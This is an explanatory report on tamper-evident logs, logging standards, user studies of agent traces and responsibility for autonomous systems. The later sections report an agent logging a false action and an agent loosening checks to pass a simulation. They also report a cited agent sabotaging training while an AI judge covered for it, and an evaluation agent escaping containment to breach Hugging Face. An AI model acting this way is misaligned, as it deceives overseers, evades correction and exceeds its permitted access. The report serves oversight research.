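In a toy version of the chain, a two-digit number stands for the contents of each record. Each new hash is the previous hash times 7, plus the record's number, cut to the last two digits. If the chain starts from 0 and the first two records are 12 and 45, the first hash is 12 and the second is 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which becomes 29.

| Record | Original contents | Stored hash | Contents after tampering | Recomputed hash |
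|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Approval screen | 45 | 29 | 45 | 29 |
| 3. Call to the bank | 81 | 84 | 18 | 21 |
| 4. Bank's response | 40 | 28 | 40 | 87 |
| 5. Agent's report | 66 | 62 | 66 | 75 |

Here, someone has changed the payee in record 3 from 81 to 18, so that the agent appears to have chosen the right supplier and the bank appears to have made the mistake. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a hash of 21 for record 3, where the log has 84. The hashes for records 4 and 5 don't match either, although nobody changed their contents.

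A forger who controls the whole log can also replace the last three stored hashes with 21, 87 and 75, so that the chain looks consistent. The auditor can detect the forgery only if somebody outside the forger's control has kept the original last hash, 62. For example, the publisher could send its latest hash to its accountant every hour. The accountant wouldn't need to see any of the records.

### What a hash chain can't detect

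An outside copy of the last hash also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log. If the forger deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining chain ends correctly at 84, with no sign that two records are missing. But the accountant's copy of the last hash is 62, not 84, which shows that the log once continued.

An outside copy protects only the records that existed when it was made. If the publisher sends a hash at 9:00 and another at 10:00, a forger has nearly 45 minutes to rewrite the record of a payment made at 9:15. A system that makes large payments should therefore send hashes more often, or right after each payment.

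A hash chain can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If the agent had another way to reach the bank, such as a stray access token like the one in the PocketOS case, it could make a payment without creating a log entry, and every hash would still be correct. Comparing the log with the bank statement would expose the missing entry, because the bank keeps its statement independently.

Some missing events are easier to catch because the system expects them. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen. Under that definition, if the bank's response doesn't arrive, that is an event to record.

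Hashing also preserves an entry whether or not it is true. If the agent's software recorded payee 18 but sent payee 81 to the bank, the chain would protect the false record. A *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, identifies who vouched for a record but doesn't make the record true. A publisher that holds the key can also rewrite the log and sign the new version.

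Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it doesn't cover who holds the keys or whether anyone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash. A signed log that one company controls alone may be weaker evidence than a simple hash chain whose latest hash is sent to an outside accountant every hour.

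### What a protected log costs

To check one record in a simple chain against the last hash, an auditor needs all the records that come after it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this by using a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. An auditor who has the root can check one record using only the hashes that lie beside its path up the tree. With 10,000 records, that takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The publisher could prove that one payment was in its log without showing the auditor the other 9,999 records.

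Zhang argues that computer owners are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their machines, and built a program, PunkGo, to provide one. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks whether they have permission, records the permitted ones and returns a receipt. If an action needs a person's approval, PunkGo logs the request and the person's response.

On a desktop computer, PunkGo typically took 0.7 milliseconds to process an action that only read data and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. It could handle about 400 actions a second. For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, the total daily delay would be about a quarter of a second. In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and altered the third of five stored events, and the check against the original root detected the change.

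PunkGo slows down as the log grows, however. Producing a proof took about 19 milliseconds with 10,000 records, and a test with 100,000 proved impractical because adding each record required loading all the earlier hashes, a problem Zhang considers fixable. An agent taking 200 actions a day would reach 100,000 records in less than a year and a half.

A limit that matters more for evidence is that someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, change the records and rebuild the tree. On a home computer, that person is usually the owner. If the woman who bought the boots used her own log in a dispute with her bank, the bank could reasonably object that she might have rewritten it, unless she had been sending the tree's roots to someone else.

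PunkGo also doesn't log actions that it rejects for lack of permission. If an agent tried 30 times to open a forbidden folder, the permanent record would contain none of those attempts, although they might be the first sign that something was wrong. Zhang describes this as a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging rejections as an option. When an agent runs a command, PunkGo checks the format of the agent's report but not its accuracy, so it records what the agent claims to have done.

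The system that Nian and colleagues tested sits between the agent and its tools, so it records each call before the tool carries it out. Including the time to check each call against the rules, it added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. The model itself usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The system blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which program made each call, but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

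They also tested whether an auditor could tell which agent did what without the logs. Their method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's wording that someone with the key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it linked about 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to settle a dispute, and it doesn't show whether a payment went through.

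Both papers suggest that the slowdown from logging is a poor reason not to keep a protected log. But each team tested its own software, and neither followed a real incident from complaint to verdict. Storing screen contents, checking outside systems and paying people to investigate are probably a much larger burden than the few milliseconds logging adds to each action.

### Recorders in cars and robots

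Vehicle regulators have already had to decide which events to record. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, requires cars to have a *data storage system for automated driving*, mainly to establish whether the driver or the automated system was in control. This storage system records when automated driving switches on or off, whether the driver took over by steering, braking or accelerating, and when and why the car issued a takeover request. It also records emergency manoeuvres, minimal-risk manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. A separate *event data recorder* stores details such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash.

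Each entry in the data storage system contains an event code, a reason where one applies, the date and time, and the software version. Suppose a car issues a takeover request at 14:03:10, the driver turns the wheel at 14:03:14, and the car hits a barrier at 14:03:16. The record shows that the driver had been steering for about two seconds before the crash, but not whether she understood the situation. Times are accurate only to about a second, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 31 metres.

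The rules for driverless systems that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 also include provisions on this kind of data storage, according to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, lists the new UN Regulation as No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The site says officials were still amending its data recording specifications in the final version that month. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so this one can't take effect before the end of 2026.

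If nobody in a car is expected to drive, a record of who was in control is much less informative, because the answer will almost always be the system. An investigator will need to know what the car detected and how it responded. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots, based on aircraft flight recorders, that would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They thought investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

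In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues imagine an older woman, Rose, whose care robot is supposed to call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor, with the robot wandering nearby. A log of outgoing calls would show only that the robot didn't call anyone. If the log also recorded the robot's sensor data and internal state, investigators could tell whether it failed to detect the fall, or detected it and didn't try to call.

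The team planned to test the approach in staged accidents, with volunteers acting as witnesses and investigators. Staging helps because the organisers know what happened, so they can check whether the investigators reach the right answer and which data they needed. In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which covers sensor readings, movements and control decisions. A developer of software agents could run the same kind of test by staging a wrong payment and giving the log to someone who didn't see it happen.

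### Standards for AI logs

Without a common standard, every developer chooses its own fields and formats, and an investigator whose case involves three companies has to reconcile three kinds of log. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to help. According to its StandICT.eu catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system.

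The ISO/IEC standard for AI system logging was close to completion in mid-2026. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June. The project page of the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), already dates the standard 2026 but lists the European version as a final draft. A buyer should therefore ask which version a product claims to follow.

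CEN's draft is the European companion to this standard and connects it to the EU's AI Act, which has its own record-keeping duties. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN has scheduled publication for May 2027. It requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and asks providers to base the level of detail on the harm that could result. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, they must keep logs for longer.

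For the purposes of the Act, the draft defines *traceability* as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The publisher's agent could arguably meet that definition without storing the approval screen, since its intended purpose is to pay listed suppliers. A company that wants to know why its finance officer approved the wrong payment will probably have to record more than the standard requires.

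## Testing whether controls and logs help users understand outcomes

A log can contain everything an investigator needs and still leave ordinary users unable to tell what happened. To test whether a log or control helps users, a designer first has to decide what users should be able to do after using it.

Suppose a program stops a woman's housing benefit. She earns £900 a month and the limit is £1,500, but in March her employer also paid her £1,200 that it owed her from the year before. The program took her monthly income to be £2,100. The official who reviews the case sees a short trace: "Checked income. Income above limit. Stopped payment." An official who understands this outcome can do three things:

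- *Tell whether it is right.* The decision is wrong, because the woman's usual income is below the limit.
- *Say what caused it.* The program counted a one-off payment as regular income.
- *Predict what a changed instruction would do.* If the office told the program to spread one-off payments over 12 months, her income would come to £1,000 and the benefit would continue.

A person may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an official who knows the claimant may realise that the decision is wrong but not know why the program made it.

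*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) measured how well people understood a system separately from how well they felt they understood it. To test *objective understanding*, the study asked people to identify the factors behind the system's output and predict its output under changed conditions. To measure *perceived understandability*, it asked how confident they were that they could predict and use the system. The short trace might score well on perceived understandability because it is clear and easy to read, even though it omits the one-off payment.

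### What people miss in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a software agent's work. Most of the team were at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and produces a trace that contains its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

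In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of paying for four visits. Participants working with the agent got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

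The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants found this out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so they might have counted more failures under a stricter standard.

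Another task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, then read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the entry was false. The participant needed to check the cart itself, just as the publisher in the Harlow case needed to check its bank statement.

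These results measure how well the person and the agent did together, so they don't show how well the person understood the outcome. For example, both participants who learned about the residency assumption asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them. Participants also had different standards. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. A test of understanding therefore needs tasks whose right answers are set in advance.

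### Why a sensible process misleads

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 participants tasks the agent had finished and asked whether its answers were correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. One such assumption was that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

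| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." That is a good reason to approve of a plan, but the agent can still carry out one of its steps badly. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A flowchart could show the same sensible plan whether or not the agent made a mistake.

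A list of requirements focuses the reader on the result. For a Friday train ticket, for example, the reader can check whether the agent looked up Friday's price. The list in the study could also show what the agent had failed to find, which the other two summaries didn't make clear. One participant said those summaries conveyed confidence in the result when there wasn't any.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The study tested each summary on a different set of three tasks, so participants may have done better with the list because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot. The 39% and 65% are 9 and 15 of 23 answers. Participants could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Participants took longer with the list, and several complained that it was hard to connect to what the agent had done.

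### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary trace with a new interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions. It linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web.

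The researchers reported the results as *effect sizes*, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The standard deviation for the two groups combined was about 1.34:

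(4.82 − 3.64) ÷ 1.34 = 0.88

The correction brings this down to roughly the published figure of 0.85.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

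The small gain in accuracy is a difference of two judgements, with 37 of 48 correct using the new interface and 35 using the ordinary trace. The paper's averages imply that both extra correct judgements were about right answers, which two people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. Participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one helped them find errors faster but did not help them find more.

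The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident on average when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), and that doubt could have led them to check further before acting. With the new interface, they were about as confident in wrong answers (4.82) as in right ones (4.71), so they no longer had that warning.

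The green ticks may have contributed to this. If the agent's trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the new interface showed a tick, because the researchers had prepared the list from the agent's own account. A reader could easily mistake the tick for an independent check. Participants also tended to check the parts they could verify quickly, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

With samples this small, the true effects could be quite different from the estimates. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from moderate harm to a large benefit, so the study can't show that the interface made no difference. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for participants' confidence barely excludes it. That last result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, some of which probably came from the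 same people. All the participants had used agents before, and less experienced users might do worse.

### Whether control teaches people how a system works

Unlike a log, a control lets people change something and see what happens, which might improve their understanding. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this with 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training. Each had ten minutes to change the patient records used to train a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, with the aim of improving the model. Half did this by hand, choosing which factors, such as age and blood pressure, to include and what range of values to allow. The other half chose which of the software's proposed corrections to apply.

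Participants answered questions testing their objective understanding before and after this task. Scores rose in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only among those who made the changes by hand (p = .019, compared with p = .093 for the automated group). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

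It is tempting to conclude that direct control improved understanding. But to find out whether it did so more than the automated approach, the researchers had to compare the two groups' gains with each other, and that comparison gave p = .68. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose scores rise by 8 points in the manual group and 6 in the automated group, with standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, of 3.4 and 3.6. Dividing each gain by its standard error gives

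8 ÷ 3.4 = 2.35 and 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67

Only the manual group's figure exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. But the gains differ by just 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(3.4² + 3.6²), or about 5:

2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

This is far below the threshold. The manual group's gain is barely significant and the automated group's just misses significance, but the two gains are nearly the same size.

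A study of this size could miss a modest difference, so the result doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good for understanding. The manual group's gain may also have come from practice rather than from steering the model, since people answered the questions twice and could consult a dashboard explaining the model each time. A third group that used the dashboard without changing the model would have helped to separate these explanations.

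Among participants who edited the data by hand, 84% made the model more accurate than it was at the start, compared with 67% in the automated group. An organisation might reasonably offer manual control for that reason, but it shouldn't expect this to help its staff understand the system better.

### Taking part in an agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied control over a software agent with a larger sample of 248 people, who used the agent for six everyday tasks, such as changing money and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither. The researchers then asked whether people trusted the plan and its execution. They called trust *calibrated* when people trusted a correct plan or execution, or distrusted a wrong one.

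The agent's original plan was right for three of the six tasks, so a person who trusted every original plan would have had calibrated trust half the time. The four groups had calibrated trust 50% or 51% of the time on average. Depending on the task and group, trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases when the original plan was good, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. People apparently trusted nearly everything, whether or not they could edit the plan.

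He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. One task required two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to use the plan as written got the right result. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got the right result, so most of them either missed the flaw or failed to fix it.

Control helped more when people could see the agent doing something wrong. In a task involving a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, but it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for people who couldn't. But in an alarm-setting task where the agent's plan was already right, letting people edit the plan reduced success from about 92% to about 79%.

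Involvement also lowered people's confidence, whereas the new interface in the Microsoft research raised it. People did not become reliably better at telling correct results from incorrect ones in either case. Measuring confidence alone would have made the new interface look helpful and user control look harmful, regardless of how well either group understood the agent's work.

The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, in a simulated environment. Participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but its plans might look even more convincing when they were wrong, though the study can't show that.

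### Noticing mistakes while doing something else

People often leave an agent running while they do other work, then have to understand what it did when they return. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two errors in each column of 16 entries. Participants gained 3 points for each correct entry and lost 12 for each wrong one left in the spreadsheet, so they had a strong reason to check the agent's work.

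Chang and colleagues compared an ordinary chat window with two alternatives. One added a small display that summarised the agent's progress in text. The other, Sidekick, added a display with a picture of the agent's screen and a colour that changed when the agent seemed to be in trouble. When people returned, Sidekick also gave a spoken summary and replayed the agent's recent actions on the screen.

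The spreadsheets contained an average of 2.51 errors with the chat window, 2.32 with the text display and 1.31 with Sidekick. People didn't spend reliably more time monitoring the agent with Sidekick, and their trust in the system and confidence in their work were about the same with all three. This is more encouraging than the Microsoft result, because people left fewer errors uncorrected without becoming more confident.

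The two results aren't directly comparable, however. Anyone can check a score against a reference table in seconds, whereas checking the price of an aquarium pass may require reading several web pages. It is also unclear which part of Sidekick helped. The colour turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so it may not have changed in response to the two planted errors, and the replay may have done more to reveal them.

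Sidekick used a separate model to compare screenshots from before and after each action and judge whether the action had worked. That may be a better basis for a warning than the agent's own account, although the separate model can make mistakes too.

The experiment measured only whether people fixed mistakes, not whether they could explain what had caused a wrong entry or predict what the agent would do with a different instruction. Someone who corrects two scores may not know whether the agent misread the table or typed the wrong number, and so may not know where else to look for errors.

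### Whether people open the record

In most of these experiments, researchers showed people the agent's trace and asked them to check its work. Outside a laboratory, people may never open the trace. Since 2016, Google has offered a page called My Activity, where users can see their past searches, videos and locations. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, surveyed 153 Americans who had used their Google accounts for more than three years and found that only 36% had ever visited the page.

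The researchers had participants explore their own history for two minutes. On average, people scrolled past about 100 entries, spending little more than a second on each. Afterwards, 76% said the page helped them understand what data Google collects, but the survey didn't test whether they could say what Google had collected or what it did with the data. One participant complained that the page showed what they had done but not how Google was using that information.

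After looking at the page, 40% of participants were less concerned about Google's data collection and 15% were more concerned, although about a third said there was more data than they had expected. Only 25% planned to use Google's products differently. As with the placebo sliders, the fact that the page reassured people is poor evidence that it gave them effective control. There was no comparison group, so other parts of the survey may also have influenced the answers.

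Older records are harder for users to check. Farke and colleagues found that 92% of participants remembered a recent search from their history, but only 53% remembered one from 18 months earlier. A user who opens an agent's log long after the event may therefore be unable to tell whether an entry is correct.

Voice assistants keep similar histories. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) compared Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft and found that only Apple didn't give users access to their stored voice data, though it let them request its deletion.

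These findings are several years old, and a history page is less prominent than a trace shown beside an agent's answer. But people don't always read a prominent trace. When Microsoft's participants judged finished tasks using summaries, only half of them used the full trace, which was on the same screen.

The benefit of a trace depends on how often people open it as well as on how well they understand it. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, its user opens the trace for 30% of them, and she recognises 54% of the mistakes she examines, the rate in the last Microsoft study. She will find

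10 × 0.3 × 0.54 = 1.6

A redesign that raised recognition to 70% would increase this to 2.1. An alert that led her to open the trace for 60% of the mistakes would increase it to 3.2, even if the trace stayed the same.

### A test protocol

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a new trace helps its officials understand the program's decisions. It could run the following test:

1. *Choose finished cases with known answers.* Specialists agree beforehand which decisions are right and what caused each wrong one. The right decisions should be as complicated as the wrong ones, or officials may simply learn to distrust complicated cases.
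2. *Plant different kinds of error.* In some cases the program misreads a figure, in some it never looks for a document, in some it makes an unstated assumption, and in some the log contains a false entry. Officials need access to the original documents, because they can't detect a false entry from the log alone.
3. *Compare the new trace with the existing log and with no log.* Every case should appear equally often in all three conditions, so that no version gets the easy ones. Each official sees a given case only once.
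4. *Ask for a decision before asking for opinions.* The official says whether the decision is right and how confident she is. She then says what caused it and predicts what the program would do if one fact or instruction changed. The office runs the program with that change to check her prediction.
5. *Record the time taken.* If checking a decision takes longer than making it from scratch, the office may be better off without the program.
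6. *Ask how well informed she feels.* This result should stay separate from the others.

The office could also test a control by letting a random half of the officials change the program's instructions and rerun the case. It should then compare the two halves directly, to avoid the mistake that is easy to make with the healthcare results.

Some invented results show why the office needs all these measures:

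| | No log | Existing log | New trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions recognised | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Right decisions rejected | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Causes correctly identified | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Effects of a change correctly predicted | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Average time per case | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong decision, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
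| Feeling informed, out of 7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The officials like the new trace, work quickly with it and recognise the most errors. But if the program gets 900 of every 1,000 decisions right, they would find 60 of its 100 mistakes and wrongly reject 225 good decisions, compared with 55 mistakes found and 90 good decisions rejected using the existing log. With the new trace, they also explain fewer decisions correctly and are more confident about the errors they accept. The office should probably keep the existing log and look for a way to make it quicker to read.

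The right share of planted errors depends on what the office wants to learn. If half the cases are wrong, as in the last Microsoft study, the test measures what officials can understand when they try. Errors need to be rare in a test of what officials notice during ordinary work, as they do in a trial of an override.

The test needs about 160 judgements of wrong decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in recognition from 55% to 70%. If each official judges five wrong decisions in one condition, that means at least 32 officials per condition, and probably more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A trial with 12 people can still help the office find out why they misread a trace and fix the worst problems before the larger test.

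If the new trace does well, the office should put it into everyday use for a few weeks without telling officials when to open it, and count how often they do.

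## Using override and log records to decide who is responsible

People who agree about what an autonomous system did may still disagree about who is responsible for it, partly because the word has several meanings. Take the case in which a publisher's agent sent Harlow Paint the £4,800 that the publisher owed Harlow Print:

- *Causing* an outcome means contributing to it. The agent's choice of payee, the approval screen that cut off the supplier's name and the finance officer's tap on "approve" all helped cause the mistake.
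- *Being answerable* for an outcome means having to explain it and put it right. The publisher's finance director may have to do both, even if she was on holiday that day.
- *Being blamed* means that other people think someone acted wrongly, whether or not they are right.
- *Being legally liable* means that the law requires someone to pay compensation or accept a penalty. An employer is often liable for its employees' mistakes without having done anything wrong itself.

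A log is mostly evidence about causal responsibility. The other three kinds of responsibility also depend on what people knew, could have done and had agreed to do.

### An order for the inquiry

An investigator should first reconstruct the events, then ask who could have prevented the harm, and only then ask which of those people had a duty to prevent it. For example, if a finance officer's job is to check payments, an investigator who starts with duties will quickly settle on her and may never look at what her screen showed.

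The investigator can find out who could have prevented the harm by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the payment would still have gone wrong.

| Who | What they could have done | Would it have stopped the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Typed the account number in her request | Perhaps not, since the attached invoice already gave it |
| Finance officer | Compared the invoice with the supplier's record | Yes, if she had access to both and time to look |
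| Publisher | Removed its former decorators from the supplier list | Yes |
| Developer | Made the agent ask when two suppliers have similar names | Probably |
| Bank | Checked that the payee's name matched the account | No, because both belonged to Harlow Paint |

Several people could have prevented this loss, so who is responsible depends on their duties. These may come from the law, a contract, a job or a profession's standards. If the developer had warned the publisher that the screen cut off long names, and the publisher had ignored the warning, the publisher would bear more of the responsibility.

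Someone who couldn't act at the critical moment may still be responsible for getting into that position. A driver searching the floor for his phone can't brake in time, but he could have left the phone where it was. So the investigator has to look back for the points when someone could still have changed the outcome and had reason to.

### When nobody seems responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no one can justly be held responsible for some of the actions of machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, so Matthias thought that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control it, even in principle, and that it would be unjust to hold them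 responsible for what it did. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he concluded that society would have to face a growing class of actions for which no one is responsible.

The weak point in this argument is how much a person needs to predict to be responsible. The developer could easily have foreseen that the agent would sometimes confuse similar names, even though they couldn't have known it would confuse these two suppliers on this morning. Matthias also meant his conclusion to cover legal liability, where it is harder to defend because the law already makes some people, such as the owners of certain dangerous animals, pay for harm they couldn't predict.

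The ethicist Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable. Whether anyone is responsible for a machine's conduct depends on what people decide when they develop and deploy it. They could, for example, refuse to deploy a system until somebody agrees to answer for it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared some human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. These operators have little control over an automated system but absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its reputation.

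One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve in the cooling system stuck open. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed. The operators therefore believed it was shut while coolant escaped, and they later took much of the blame. The message "I've paid Harlow Print" similarly reported what the agent had tried to do.

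A usage log can make this problem worse. It identifies the finance officer and gives the time of her tap to the second, but it has no record of a designer's decision two years earlier to cut off long names. To avoid blaming someone just because they appear in the log, an investigator also needs design documents, earlier complaints, staffing records and the contract with the developer.

### Human oversight as a source of false comfort

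Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, extended the criticism to the rules that put people in this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer objections to its program by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the program then does harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

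Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and present evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it. This rule could still allow oversight by people like the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who noticed faulty scores, but it would rule out a benefits program whose only safeguard is an official whose oversight nobody has tested.

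Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and still hold that a named person can be responsible for a system's decisions, provided that she has real authority, time and information. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to judge what they approve aren't really in the loop. A benefits official, for example, would need the power to refuse a decision without risking her job, and she would need to see the claimant's payslips as well as the program's total. If she accepts the post on those terms, she can answer for the program's decisions even though she can't predict all of them.

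That reply deals with much of Matthias's responsibility gap, but it can be expensive. At seven minutes a case, 1,000 decisions take about 117 hours, or about three working weeks. An agency that won't pay for those hours can't rely on this argument.

### Accountability asymmetry

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026), DeBardeleben points out that accountability affects how people act before anything goes wrong, because they know they may lose their job or professional standing if they misuse their authority. An AI system has no job or professional standing, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. He calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

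His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, either of which might hide a scientific error. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk her own future. The agent may predict the same error and still take the shortcut, because it doesn't have to bear the consequences.

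DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody expects an autopilot to have a career to lose and that the law can hold companies responsible. He doesn't want to treat the model as a legal person, and he thinks liability gives organisations a good reason to prevent harm. But liability affects the agent only through what the organisation does beforehand, so the organisation has to limit the agent's access, require independent approval and keep records that people can review. He also doubts that giving an AI system a stake in its own future would help, since it might then resist shutdown or hide its defects.

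DeBardeleben's main recommendation is that no process should be the only approver and auditor of an action it proposes. Using a second model may not be enough. He cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

He applies the same reasoning to a real break-in. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped its test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. Nobody had directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse such requests and relied on containment that failed. Anyone asking who could have prevented the attack will learn more from those three decisions than from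 most of the logged actions.

The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how much fear of consequences improves people's decisions. Elish's work suggests that this effect is limited, because a penalty can deter only someone who is able to act differently. Disciplining the finance officer won't let her successor see the supplier's full name, but making the publisher or developer bear the loss gives them a reason to fix the screen.

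### What one approval proves

The finance officer's case depends on what she approved. The log proves that someone using her account accepted a request to pay "Harlow P…" six seconds after it appeared, and that the software then had permission to make the payment.

Her approval doesn't prove that she agreed to pay the decorators. She agreed to a payment described on the screen in words that fitted either firm. Huang makes a related point about long tasks, where a record might contain 47 approvals but not show where the approved steps were leading. An approval is good evidence that someone accepted a consequence only if they could have learned what it was.

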